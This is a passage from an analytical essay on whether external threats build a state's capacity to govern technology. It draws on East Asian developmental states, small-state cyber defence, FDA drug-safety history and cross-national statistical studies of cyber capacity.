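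Zhu also claims that this kind of state declines when the threat eases. China adopted a policy of peaceful unification in the late 1970s and stopped shelling Taiwan's offshore islands. North Korea's economy was slightly larger than South Korea's in 1975 but only a quarter as large by 1990. Business groups gained influence over policy in both Taiwan and South Korea, and in 1993 South Korea abolished the board that had planned its economy for three decades.

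Zhu acknowledges that this decline had several possible causes, since both countries were also becoming democracies and the United States was pressing them to open their markets. More importantly, the governments' control over business and commitment to industrial planning declined, which is different from losing technical skill. South Korea's lead in the UN survey suggests that at least one kind of technical state capacity survived or recovered after the developmental state weakened.

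### Defence through firms and civilians

Griffith applies the conditional view to cyber defence but proposes a different mechanism. An attacker can harm a country through its banks, hospitals or power companies, and most of the people and equipment needed to stop the attack are outside the army and often outside the government. Griffith calls this a societal defence problem. The United States had little experience organising defence this way, and a former American official told Griffith, "We weren't in the business of whole of society defense."

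Small states with dangerous neighbours had already faced a similar problem, because an invasion could quickly reach all of their territory and a professional army would be too small to stop it. They therefore gave citizens and companies a part in national defence, and could extend this arrangement when cyberattacks later became a serious danger. A Finnish official, puzzled by the American interest in public-private partnerships (PPPs), said "what you call PPP, we just call Finland."

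Griffith lists six foundations of an effective cyber defence. The government must expect threats other than military operations, expect conflict to reach its own territory, and treat the breadth and character of the economy as a matter of national security. Citizens and private firms must both have a role in security, and someone must be able to see and coordinate what everyone is doing. The small states had strong versions of these foundations before the cyber era, although each found that its old model fitted badly in places.

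The main contrast is between Finland and the United States. Finland shares responsibility for society's vital functions among government, firms, the armed forces and citizens. The purpose is resilience, so that the country can keep running after a heavy blow from a large neighbour. Finland published its first national cybersecurity strategy in 2013, ten years after the United States, but soon ranked beside it.

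Griffith developed the argument from these two countries and then tested it on Israel, Singapore and Estonia. Israel's military strategy relies on deterrence, as America's does, but it organises defence more like Finland, involving conscripts, reservists and domestic industry. Its success therefore suggests that who takes part in defence matters more than the military strategy. Singapore calls on all its citizens to contribute to what it terms Total Defence. Newly independent Estonia built its military and cyber defences at the same time.

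The research took two and a half years and drew on documents, policy meetings and interviews with 95 people: 32 in Finland, 17 each in Israel and Singapore, 15 in Estonia and 14 in the United States. Interviews suit the question because officials can explain how they divided up the work, which published strategies often leave out. Their obvious weakness is that officials may find it flattering to describe a new policy as a national tradition. In Singapore, Griffith heard much the same well-rehearsed story from government, industry, the press and universities.

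The study does weaken the rival explanation that a large cybersecurity industry makes a country good at cyber defence. A 2018 list of the 500 most innovative cybersecurity firms included 350 from the United States and 42 from Israel, but only two each from Finland and Singapore and none from Estonia.

The American case limits what Griffith can conclude. The United States largely lacked the six foundations and still became a leader in cyber defence, so they cannot be necessary for a country with that much money and talent. The more defensible claim is that the foundations let a small state do well with less of both. The study also includes no state that had the foundations and failed.

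It also does not include a small, safe state that succeeded. In the 2017 UN index that Griffith cites, the leading group included New Zealand, which has fewer people than Finland and no hostile neighbour. Small size may help for a simpler reason than danger, which is that the people who run a small country's power grid, banks and police are more likely to know one another.

If Griffith is right, good cyber defence comes from an inherited institution, and the present level of threat may matter little. Finland kept conscription after the Cold War, when much of Western Europe gave it up. The measured threat to Finland in 2005 would probably have been low, although the arrangement Griffith credits was still in place. A country that comes under threat today cannot acquire decades of practice in a few years. Statistical studies that compare current threats with current capacity could therefore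 find no relationship even if past threats had mattered a great deal.

This also puts Griffith at odds with Zhu about what happens after a danger passes. Zhu expects officials to drift back towards private interests, while Griffith's argument implies a ratchet effect like the one in European taxes. Both may be right, since a government can lose its sense of urgency and still keep its reservists.

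### Threatened states that stayed weak

The conditional view was meant to explain why some threatened states fail, so those failures are its most important test. In the table below, the first three rows follow Zhu, and the last three are rough judgements about well-known history.

| State and period | Danger | Ingredient that may have been missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China under the Kuomintang, 1927–49 | Civil war and Japanese invasion | Enough calm to plan | Corruption and defeat |
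| South Vietnam, 1955–75 | Constant war | Enough calm to plan | Conquest |
| South Korea under Rhee, 1953–60 | Hostile but ruined neighbour | Intense threat | Corruption |
| Pakistan since 1947 | Repeated wars with India | Scarcity, because of foreign aid | Nuclear weapons but weak civilian services |
| Armenia, 1991–2020 | Conflict with Azerbaijan | Doubt about its patron, Russia | Weak cyber capacity |
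| Georgia, 1991–2003 | Separatist regions with Russian support | A united elite | Weak state, then rapid reform |

Pakistan is the hardest of these cases for the conditional view to explain. It has fought several wars with India, which is far larger, and it lost its eastern half in 1971. It has little oil and a large, poor population. Its military programme produced a nuclear weapon, which it tested in 1998, yet it ranks in the lower half of the UN survey of digital government.

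Foreign aid may have spared Pakistan's rulers from having to build a better civilian state, and they could rely on landowners for support instead of winning over the wider population. But South Korea and Taiwan also received a great deal of aid. The United States was also an unreliable patron for Pakistan, cutting off military aid in 1965 and again in 1990. Zhu's theory implies that such a shock should push a government towards self-reliance, and in Pakistan it may have done so, but mainly in weapons. Leaders seem to have built the capacity they thought would keep India out and neglected other kinds, much as Gennaioli and Voth's argument about taxes and war would suggest.

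Georgia faced a clear external threat for about a decade before rapid reform began. It lost control of two regions in the early 1990s, and Russia supported the separatists, yet the state remained weak until a peaceful revolution in 2003 brought in a new government. That government quickly reformed the police, tax service and public registries, and much of this happened before the 2008 war with Russia. A threat that was present throughout cannot by itself explain why reform began in 2004. It may have made the reformers more determined, but the change of leaders seems to have mattered more.

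Each failure can be explained by a missing condition, but the condition differs from case to case. Besides the intensity and length of the threat, the theories in this section include scarcity, popular pressure and Griffith's six foundations, which makes ten conditions in all. If each is either present or absent, there are 1,024 possible combinations, but only a few dozen states have faced a grave external threat since 1945. With so many conditions, a theorist can nearly always find one that was missing where a state failed.

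Scarcity is the easiest condition to check in advance, because commodity exports and foreign aid appear in public accounts. Researchers can also test Griffith's foundations by looking up conscription laws or companies' legal duties in an emergency as they stood in, say, 1990, and seeing which countries later did well. Popular pressure and the intensity of a threat depend much more on judgement, and scholars have usually made that judgement already knowing the outcome. Zhu thinks that, outside Northeast Asia, probably only Cuba and Israel faced a similar threat in the post-war developing world. That makes the theory hard to refute and of little use for predicting what will happen elsewhere.

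Armenia could provide a better test. It is small and poor in resources, and by 1993 both Turkey and Azerbaijan had closed their borders with it. It has relied on Russia for protection for most of the time since independence, but Russia did not prevent Azerbaijan from defeating it in 2020 or from taking Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory they had fought over, in 2023. If a long danger and an unreliable patron build capacity, Armenia's civilian agencies should improve markedly from 2020 onward, unless the peace treaty that Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled in August 2025 eases the danger first.

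## The view that expertise, allies and domestic accidents matter more

Some scholars treat external threat as a minor cause of a state's ability to govern emerging technology. They note that leaders who badly want a capable agency may be unable to staff one, and that governments sometimes build one without facing an enemy. They give more weight to the skills that a country's universities and firms produce, the help and examples that governments get from their partners, and accidents that make the public demand protection.

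Expertise and allies are hard to separate from threat as explanations, because a government that feels threatened may fund universities and look for allies. Domestic accidents are the clearest alternative to threat, and they matter most for the capacity to govern.

### Skills a government can hire

Expertise builds a state's capacity to govern technology slowly. Universities train scientists, who then learn in laboratories, hospitals and firms how things go wrong in practice. The government hires some of them or asks them for advice, and they write its rules, run its tests and notice what a company has left out. A sudden increase in money or political will can do little to speed this up, because training a specialist takes about a decade.

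In the autumn of 1937 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a motive to act but lacked the expertise. A new liquid medicine was killing people, and nobody was sure whether the drug or its solvent was to blame. Frances Kelsey, who later became an FDA reviewer, was then a graduate student in pharmacology at the University of Chicago. She recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that the agency had neither the scientists nor the laboratories to find the cause. The FDA telephoned her professor, Eugene Geiling, who had helped it before. His students gave some rats the drug alone, some the solvent alone, some the product as sold, and others a harmless liquid for comparison. The rats given the solvent, diethylene glycol, soon died of kidney failure.

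At about the same time, a Canadian firm asked its government for permission to use the same solvent in vanilla extract, partly to avoid a tax on alcohol. Government pharmacologists replied that they knew nothing about its toxicity and wanted more information, and the firm dropped the request when news of the American deaths arrived. The pharmacologists raised the question because they knew what to ask and a rule required the firm to consult them first, not because an enemy or a disaster had prompted them.

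If expertise is the main cause, capacity should rise with the supply of scientists, whatever the level of external threat. Safe countries with good universities should do better than threatened countries with few graduates, and a new threat should make little difference for years. The evidence on cyber capacity seems to fit this account, since Calderaro and Craig found that a country's scientific output predicted its cyber capacity more consistently than interstate rivalry did.

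But a country can have plenty of experts and still lack a capable agency if no one decides to pay for one. When Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960, the United States had a large drug industry and many fine medical schools, yet she remembered only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewing new drugs, several of them half-time. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) gives the number as seven full-time and four part-time staff. The agency paid far less than doctors could earn elsewhere, and many doctors disliked desk work. It relied on young physicians who were setting up a practice and could spare half a day, and it regularly lost people to the companies it supervised.

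### Agencies that spread by imitation

Governments also build agencies because other governments have them. A leading state or an international body develops a model. Officials from other countries learn about it at conferences and come to believe any modern state should have it. Experts then arrive with draft laws, training and sometimes money, and their government sets up its own version. A government that belongs to a body such as the European Union may be required to do so.

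Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, traced this process in the spread of national science councils, which coordinate a country's research. Finnemore found that their spread was better explained by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, teaching governments that they ought to have a council than by states' need for one. The pattern of adoption did not match which states had the most scientists, the largest research budgets or the most serious security problems. Congo, for example, set up a council in 1963, when it reported having nine research scientists and spent about 2 per cent of its national income on defence.

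In Lebanon, UNESCO helped draft the law itself. In 1961 one of its officials, Yvan de Hemptinne, proposed a three-tier council, which his superiors made him simplify. He and a Lebanese commission each drafted a bill, and UNESCO had combined the two by February 1962. Nearly all the governments that wrote their own laws also cited a UNESCO conference as the prompt. Finnemore worked mainly in UNESCO's archives in Paris and acknowledges that this could exaggerate the organisation's influence. But the lack of any match with national conditions does not depend on those archives, so the main finding seems fairly secure.

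National cybersecurity strategies spread through NATO in a similar wave. The number of members with one rose from three to 29, the entire alliance, in the decade to 2018, according to *The Emergence of Cyber Security as a National Security Policy Concern* (Kuus, 2024). Kuus interviewed 14 officials and experts, most of them from Canada, Croatia and Lithuania, about why their governments had become concerned. Croatian and Lithuanian officials pointed to EU rules, and an official who helped write Lithuania's strategy had borrowed its approach to reporting software flaws from the Netherlands. Canada had to stay aligned with the United States because the two countries share infrastructure. Lithuania was the only country where Kuus counted outside events among the causes, and one official there said that "the main driving force is threats".

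All three countries adopted a strategy, so the study cannot show that copying made the difference. Officials in a country that never wrote a strategy might have attended the same conferences and read the same documents. A larger problem is that imitation explains why an agency exists much better than it explains what the agency can do. Neither a council with only nine scientists to coordinate nor a strategy that nobody carries out is much evidence of technical state capacity.

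If this view is right, clusters of similar agencies should appear soon after a conference or directive, in both safe and exposed countries. Training should also follow partnerships. Urbanovics, in *Cyber Capacity-Building as a Geopolitical Tool*, finds that the UN, the EU and the United States work with different networks of partners and concentrate on different regions. Taiwan fits this view less well because it is highly capable but belongs to few international bodies, although its close ties with the United States may partly make up for this.

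### The poisonings of 1937

Scholars of regulation commonly hold that new laws follow a crisis, a scandal or a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls this the tragedy narrative and lists examples such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India. On this account, a product harms people in a way that is easy to understand, and newspapers and victims' families demand action. Politicians who had ignored the problem find that doing nothing would now hurt them politically, so they pass a law that gives an agency more power. The state's capacity to regulate should then rise suddenly, but mainly in the industry that caused the harm, so the same country could be strict about medicines and careless about chemical plants.

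American drug law is the standard example. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 required companies to label their medicines honestly but not to show that they were safe. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, describes how the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee came to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity, and began shipping it as Elixir Sulfanilamide in September 1937. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995), and many were children with sore throats.

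The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists onto the search. They tracked down the company's 200 salesmen, went through 20,000 sales slips at one business and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The agency could seize the product only because it was misbranded, since the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to take it off the shelves.

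A bill to replace the 1906 law had by then been stuck in Congress for years. The deaths led Congress to pass it, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. They also led to a new section requiring companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, including its chemistry, animal tests and studies of patients. The disaster thus gave the agency legal authority and made companies do the testing, but it seems to have added few staff, since the FDA had only about a dozen medical officers in 1960. The authority was also limited, because a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object within sixty days.

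The disaster only partly explains why the law passed. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out at the time that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years, and that a third, cinchophen, had caused fatal liver damage. Neither had led to a new law. In 1937 a bill was ready, the deaths came within weeks of one another, and the cause was beyond dispute. Looking only at the disasters that preceded famous laws leaves out the disasters that changed nothing. Judging the threat explanation by four capable states is the same mistake.

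### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the FDA gave Kelsey an application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. She had been there for a month, and her supervisors thought the application would be easy to review. All three reviewers found problems. The chemist, who read German, noticed mistakes in the translated documents. The pharmacologist wondered whether the drug seemed harmless to animals only because they absorbed so little of it. Kelsey, the medical officer, thought many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies.

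The agency could not just wait under the sixty-day rule, so it told the manufacturer, Merrell, that the application was incomplete, and repeated this each time the company sent more material. Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. Merrell's representative had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it. The FDA asked for more evidence, including on use in pregnancy, and the drug was still unapproved when doctors in Europe and Australia linked it to severe birth defects.

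The FDA estimates that more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities caused by thalidomide. The agency traced 17 such births in the United States, where the 1938 law had left drug trials almost unsupervised. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Merrell had sent the drug to about 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge and told some of them that they did not need to keep careful records. About 20,000 patients took it, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

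Again, Congress already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mostly about high prices and misleading advertising. After the thalidomide news, he added safety provisions drafted by the FDA, and both houses passed the bill unanimously in October 1962. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* records that the bill's original price controls were dropped. Public alarm evidently helped the safety provisions but did little for the rest of the bill.

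The 1962 law added much more to the capacity to govern than the 1938 law had. No new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it. Companies had to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to report serious side effects afterwards. The FDA could now regularly inspect factories and control the advertising of prescription drugs. Kelsey writes that companies also had to send in their studies from the start of testing, which closed the gap that Merrell had used.

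Thalidomide is an imperfect example of harm at home, because nearly all the victims were abroad. Americans were reacting to a disaster they had mostly escaped. They escaped it because an earlier disaster had given a few competent reviewers the power to keep drugs off the market. A defender of the expertise explanation can fairly point out that the same legal power would not have kept thalidomide out if the reviewers had been less careful.

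### Taiwan after SARS

SARS, a dangerous lung disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and reached Taiwan in early 2003. Taiwan's government told more than 131,000 people to stay at home, and many broke the rules. Only 45 of those told to stay at home turned out to be probable cases. The Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, takes this as a sign that isolation worked, but it may equally mean that officials confined far too many people.

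After the outbreak, the government concluded that its agencies had not worked together well enough, and it set up the National Health Command Center to coordinate them. It also kept the infrared thermometers it had installed at airports and seaports in 2003. When COVID-19 appeared, the command center carried out 124 measures in about five weeks, according to Stanford FSI's *How Taiwan Used Big Data, Transparency and a Central Command*. One linked the national health insurance database with immigration and customs records, so that a doctor would see an alert during an appointment if a patient had symptoms and had recently been somewhere risky.

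SARS led mainly to organisational changes in Taiwan, namely border screening and a body with the authority to direct other agencies. The insurance data came from a welfare programme that began in 1995, before SARS. Both the changes and the data helped Taiwan use technology and protect people from disease, but they did not make its officials noticeably better at supervising companies. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the capacity to govern than the drug laws are.

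By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 among about 23 million people. Canada, like Taiwan, had been through a SARS outbreak, which killed 44 people in Canada, and it had set up a national public health agency in 2004. Yet it recorded more than 15,000 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Being an island helped Taiwan, but the comparison suggests that an earlier outbreak is not enough to explain its success.

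The threat from China may also help explain Taiwan's early action on COVID-19. Taiwan had been on constant alert since 2003 for epidemics arising in China, according to *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan*. Travel alone would justify this, since 850,000 of Taiwan's citizens lived in China and 2.71 million visitors came from the mainland in 2019. But Taiwan's leaders also had political reasons to distrust what the Chinese government told them, and China's opposition keeps Taiwan out of the World Health Organization. Memories of SARS and fear of China both gave Taiwan reason to act early, and this one case cannot show how much each contributed.

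### Whether threat works through experts and allies

Calderaro and Craig found that national income had no detectable effect on cyber capacity once they allowed for scientific knowledge. They argue that income still matters because rich countries produce more science, which in turn produces capacity. Threat could also work indirectly, by leading states to produce more science.

Suppose two countries are equally rich, and every 1,000 engineers add 10 points to a country's capacity score. The safe country trains 1,000 engineers and scores 10. The other trains 2,000 because it fears its neighbour, and scores 20, so threat accounts for the whole difference. A researcher who compares only countries with the same number of engineers will find that threat makes no difference, but would find the same if threat had never affected training. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to ask why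 the countries trained their engineers, and in particular whether training expanded after the threat grew.

Kelsey's career is a small example of how external threat can build expertise. Wartime research helped to train her, and she later became one of the people who kept thalidomide off the American market. When the Dutch East Indies fell in the Second World War, the Allies lost about 90 per cent of their supply of quinine, the main treatment for malaria. The American government paid universities to look for substitutes, and together with British and Australian laboratories they screened more than 14,000 substances. Kelsey joined the work in Chicago, where she and a colleague found that rabbit embryos, unlike adult rabbits, could not break down quinine. She therefore knew well before 1960 that a drug could affect an unborn child differently from its mother.

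Kelsey already had a doctorate in pharmacology when the project began, so the war accounts for only part of her skill. Her case still suggests how the causes may fit together, since her authority to hold up the application came from the poisonings of 1937.

Allies can also spread the effect of a threat to states that don't feel threatened themselves. An official at the Council of Europe told Kuus that the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia had been a major driver of policy across Europe. If so, Croatia, where Kuus found no sign that outside events mattered, may have copied rules that exist partly because of those attacks. Science councils may have spread in a similar way. Britain set up a government department for scientific research in the middle of the First World War, and Congo created a science council half a century later because UNESCO recommended one.

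This would make threat important to the world as a whole, but if danger in one country leads thirty others to create new agencies, a country's own level of danger will be a poor guide to its capacity. The threat explanation works better for states that joined the alliance because of danger, as Lithuania largely did.

### When a disaster counts as a threat

Defenders of the threat explanation can also argue that a domestic accident works as a perceived threat. Leaders act when they fear losing something important, and it may not matter much whether they fear an army or a dangerous medicine. In both cases an urgent danger overcomes the opposition that had blocked reform, and the American drug bills seem to have passed this way.

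This argument has some merit, but it defines "threat" too broadly. Almost every reform responds to something that worried somebody. If poisonings, epidemics and lost elections all count as threats, no reform could count as evidence against the explanation, and it would no longer give any reason to expect Estonia or Israel to govern emerging technology better than Portugal.

The wider meaning also hides a difference in who gains power. In Taylor's account, creative insecurity strengthens leaders against the people whom a new technology harms. After the 1937 poisonings and the thalidomide cases, people who had been harmed, or feared they might be, gained influence and the manufacturers lost it. A government worried about invasion has reason to protect a company that makes something it needs and to keep the product's faults secret, whereas one facing the parents of poisoned children has reason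 to publish the faults and restrain the company.

A more modest version of the defence is that any kind of danger can make leaders act, including danger from other states. This is probably true, but it means that exposed states have no particular advantage in learning to govern technology, because dangerous products are sold in safe countries too.

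## Whether more threatened countries have more cyber capacity

Case histories can show that danger, expertise, allies or an accident mattered in one country, but not how often each matters. Answering that question requires statistics on many countries. The best available statistics are on cyber capacity, meaning a country's laws, agencies, skills and plans for protecting its computer networks. Researchers who use them disagree about whether threat matters, partly because they measure threat differently and partly because they are trying to explain different outcomes.

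### Why cyber capacity is a good test

Cyber capacity is recent enough that researchers can compare nearly every government from the same starting point and see which ones moved first. Russia published the first national cyber strategy in 2000, when hardly any state had a military cyber unit. Almost none of these states has since disappeared, so there is little of the survivorship bias that affects studies of European taxation. The ITU also scores nearly every country, including the threatened states with little capacity and the safe states with a lot that a study of four famous states leaves out.

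The choice of cyber capacity as a test also gives the threat explanation an advantage. Hostile states use computer networks to spy and sabotage, so a government with enemies has an obvious reason to protect its own networks. If threat makes little difference even to cyber capacity, it is unlikely to make much difference to how well a government supervises the companies in its market.

There are still few studies of this question. In *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?*, Ruohonen (2020) called the existing cross-country studies outliers and warned that assigning a number to a whole country is often a political act.

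### A score of power as a measure of danger

In *Determinants of Cyber Readiness* (2019), Makridis and Smeets compared whether countries are better prepared for cyberattacks when they face more danger, depend more on computer networks, or have more to spend. Readiness was higher in countries with a more threatening environment and in those that depended heavily on networks. National resources, including real GDP, had no detectable relationship with readiness. Singapore, the United States, Malaysia, Oman and Estonia had the highest readiness scores.

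The study's indicator of threat was the score of material power that Calderaro and Craig object to. China and the United States rank at the top of that score, and Estonia ranks near the bottom. The result is therefore weaker support for the threat explanation than it appears to be, although the list of leaders includes two of the small states that inspired the explanation.

If the indicator measures power, the finding means that large and heavily armed states were better prepared. That may be because powerful states make more enemies, but it may also be because they had more people and money. The claim that resources do not matter would also be doubtful, because the score that did predict readiness is largely a count of resources. The finding also cannot explain Estonia or Singapore, which such a score would place among the least threatened countries in the world.

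Makridis and Smeets defend the indicator by pointing to earlier research on nuclear weapons that also used it to measure threat. The score would make more sense as a measure of threat if researchers took it from a country's enemies, since a strong neighbour is more dangerous than a weak one. Makridis and Smeets also report that a country's score in one year predicts its score in the next almost perfectly (a coefficient of 0.993). That stability suits a measure of power, which changes slowly, but the score would barely register changes in danger, which can happen within weeks.

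### Counting rivals

Calderaro and Craig ran a similar test, using the number of each country's rivals instead of the power score. They collected data on 193 states, but missing data reduced the sample to 142 for the 2014 and 2017 ITU indices and 114 for the e-Governance Academy's index. For each index, they estimated how a country's score changes with one more rival, holding constant its income, science, internet use, form of government, civil wars and memberships of international organisations.

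Each additional rival was associated with almost no change in a country's cyber capacity score. The estimated change was −0.0008 on the 2014 ITU index and 0.003 on the 2017 one, both of which run from 0 to 1, and −0.497 on the academy's 100-point index. None of these estimates is statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. Past cyber incidents were associated with a higher score on the 2014 index, but not on the other two.

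Scientific output, measured by journal articles per million people, was the only variable that predicted all three indices. Each one-unit increase in its logarithm was associated with increases of 0.0461, 0.0515 and 4.201 in the indices. Developed countries published an average of 1,127 articles per million people, and the least developed countries published 11. If the logarithms are natural, that gap corresponds to about 0.21 on the 2014 index, a large part of the difference between the two groups' average scores.

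These results rule out a very large effect of rivalry, but not a moderate one. The margins of error around both ITU estimates extend to about 0.03 per rival, nearly as much as the difference associated with doubling a country's scientific output.

Scientific output may also be a proxy for how well a country's government works in general. It correlates more strongly with the legal part of the 2014 index (0.62) than with the technical part (0.56), although passing a law takes fewer engineers than running a response team. The gap is small, but it suggests that the regressions may attribute some of the effect of good government to science.

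Countries with more civil war scored higher on both ITU indices. This goes against Taylor's theory of creative insecurity, in which domestic conflict holds innovation back. Calderaro and Craig suggest that governments in these countries may want strong cyber policies to crack down on dissent. If so, a high score can reflect a government's wish to control its own people.

### Response teams and military units

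An index adds many different things together. Craig's doctoral thesis, *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain* (2020), looked instead at two bodies: the national computer incident response team, which is defensive and usually civilian, and a military unit for computer network operations, which may attack as well as defend. Craig, one of the two scholars who had counted rivals, recorded which of 194 states had each body in each year from 2000 to 2017.

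The thesis starts from the idea that a state acts when it has both opportunity, which comes from resources, and willingness, which comes from danger. Simple counts fit this idea. States with at least one rival had a military cyber unit in 15 per cent of the years studied, compared with 6 per cent for states without a rival. For response teams, the figures were 35 and 27 per cent, a much smaller relative gap.

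Craig then controlled for other differences between countries in four versions of a regression. Each additional rival multiplied the odds of having a military unit by 2.1 to 2.8, and the result was significant in all four versions. Each additional rival multiplied the odds of having a response team by 1.5 to 2.3, and the result was significant in three of the four.

Among resources, skill mattered more than money. Craig measured programming skill by a country's medals at international school competitions in mathematics and informatics, relative to how often it took part. For an otherwise average country, raising skill from average to one standard deviation above average increased the predicted chance of having a military unit from 12 to 33 per cent. Raising the number of rivals by one standard deviation from average increased it from 12 to 28 per cent. Income and the size of the software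 industry had little effect once Craig accounted for skill.

Some measures of threat, such as rivalry with the United States, had no detectable effect on either body. States were no more likely to create a military cyber unit when their rivals had one, contrary to what arms race theory would predict. Past cyber incidents were significant in only two of the four versions for each body.

Time was the most consistent predictor. The odds of having a military cyber unit rose by between 35 and 47 per cent a year, regardless of a country's skills or enemies. In these estimates, one more rival raised the odds by about as much as two or three extra years did. Threat may therefore have had more influence on when states created these units than on whether they ever would. Craig forecast that Ireland, which has no hostile neighbour, would be among the next states to create one.

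Craig's earlier article, *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* (2018), makes a similar point about attacks. Craig counted new military units in 95 countries that had suffered a known cyber operation. Countries created a unit in 9.8 per cent of the years that followed a recent attack and in 3.1 per cent of other years. Yet 32 of the 51 new units were created in years without a recent attack, because those years were much more common.

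### Allies and the spread of strategies

The steady rise suggests that governments were copying one another. *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity* (Kostyuk, 2024) studies when states began to develop military cyber capacity between 2000 and 2018, and argues that alliances explain the timing more consistently than threats alone. An ally with cyber capacity has reason to help a partner without it, because an attacker can exploit the partner's weaknesses to harm both. With that help, building capacity costs the partner less than starting alone. The partner may also invest in cyber capacity so that its allies will not abandon it in a conventional war.

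Fear of abandonment is hard to separate from external threat, since a state that expected no attack would have little reason to worry about losing its allies. Zhu made a similar argument about South Korea and Taiwan in the 1960s. Threat may therefore affect cyber capacity partly through alliances, and a regression that treats the two as competing explanations could overstate the role of alliances.

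National cybersecurity strategies spread in a similar way. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), in *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, found that 17 countries had adopted a first strategy by the end of 2010 and another 80 did so in the next eight years. Their model estimates how quickly countries without a strategy adopt one. The results are hazard ratios, where 1 means no difference in the adoption rate and 1.25 means a rate 25 per cent higher.

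Kostyuk and Sidorova compared countries one standard deviation apart on each factor. The ratio for past cyberattacks was 1.03, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.15, so they detected no effect. The ratio for having adversaries with strategies was also 1.03. The ratios were 1.33 for belonging to more international organisations and 1.25 for having allies with strategies.

The Organization of American States, Kostyuk and Sidorova's main example of an organisation helping governments, does not fit these results very well. It sent experts to help Colombia, Panama, Jamaica and others write their strategies, but in one of the paper's additional checks, its members adopted strategies at only about half the rate of other countries. The organisation may have chosen to help governments that were already slow to adopt strategies, in which case its help could have worked even though the region lagged.

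Allies also tend to share enemies. If Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all wrote strategies because they feared Russia, this would appear in the model as an effect of their alliance, because the model's measure of danger includes only large, publicly known cyber campaigns. Kostyuk and Sidorova acknowledge in an appendix the more general problem that observational data cannot separate allies' influence on one another from the similarities that made them allies.

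Kirisci and Haskologlu, in *How Does Military Professionalization Affect Cyber Capacity Development?* (2025), reused part of Kostyuk's data and found much stronger support for the threat explanation. They studied what led governments to give their defence ministries a new cybersecurity duty. The odds of a government doing so were between 11 and 28 times higher when its adversaries had begun to develop cyber capacity, while membership of military organisations had no detectable effect.

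Effects that large are suspicious because the estimates probably rest on only a few dozen events. Governments added such a duty in about 4 per cent of the years in the full data, and Kirisci and Haskologlu had the information they needed for less than a third of those years. Membership of military organisations is also a poor test of Kostyuk's argument, which is about allies that already have cyber capacity and can share it.

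### Whether the results conflict

The table below puts the studies side by side. A country-year is one country observed in one year.

| Study | Design | Measure of threat | Outcome | Result for threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makridis and Smeets | Comparison of countries | National material power | Cyber readiness | Positive |
| Calderaro and Craig | 114 to 142 countries, mostly 2014 data | Number of rivals; past incidents | Three cyber capacity indices | Nothing for rivals; incidents positive on one index |
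| Craig | 194 states, 2000–17 | Number of rivals | Military cyber unit | Positive in four versions of four |
| Craig | The same | Number of rivals | National response team | Positive in three versions of four |
| Kostyuk | Many countries, 2000–18 | Threat environment | Start of military cyber capacity | Alliances a more consistent explanation |
| Kirisci and Haskologlu | 472 to 738 country-years, 2000–18 | Adversaries' cyber capacity | New cyber duty for the defence ministry | Strongly positive |
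| Kostyuk and Sidorova | 160 countries, 1999–2018 | Past attacks; adversaries' strategies | First national strategy | Nothing detectable |

Leaving aside Makridis and Smeets, whose measure of threat is the weakest, threat predicts military outcomes better than civilian ones. It predicts cyber units and new duties for defence ministries, but not national strategies or scores on general indexes, which mostly measure civilian laws, plans and agencies. The results for response teams are somewhere in between. This pattern makes sense if leaders who fear another state mainly want their armed forces to be ready. It resembles Pakistan's experience, where a serious threat led to a nuclear weapon but not to good civilian services.

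I would be careless to treat that pattern as settled.

Craig's results for military units and response teams differ by no more than the margins of error, even though only the military result was significant every time. And Kostyuk, who also studied a military outcome, found that threat explained it less consistently than alliances did.

Timing may account for some of the disagreement. If having a rival leads a country to build cyber capacity two or three years sooner, a study that follows countries from year to year will detect the difference. An index may miss it, because a response team earns the same points whether it is two years old or ten, so the difference disappears once other countries catch up. Timing can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because many countries had still not caught up in 2014, when Calderaro and Craig's earliest index already showed no link between having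 a rival and cyber capacity.

Threat might also affect whether a state assigns cyber defence to soldiers or civilians without changing how well they do it. Miguel Gomez examines why states make different choices in a 2016 article in *Global Security and Intelligence Studies*. If two governments each hired 200 equally skilled network specialists, and only the one with a hostile neighbour put them in the army, Craig's data would record a military unit in that country alone, though both had gained the same skill. Kirisci and Haskologlu add that some military cyber commands have little operational ability despite heavy investment, so even having a military unit may be weak evidence of capacity.

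None of these outcomes measures the capacity to govern. The studies offer at most indirect evidence on oversight. They find little connection between threat and the civilian side of cybersecurity, where regulators would normally work.

### When skill makes danger visible

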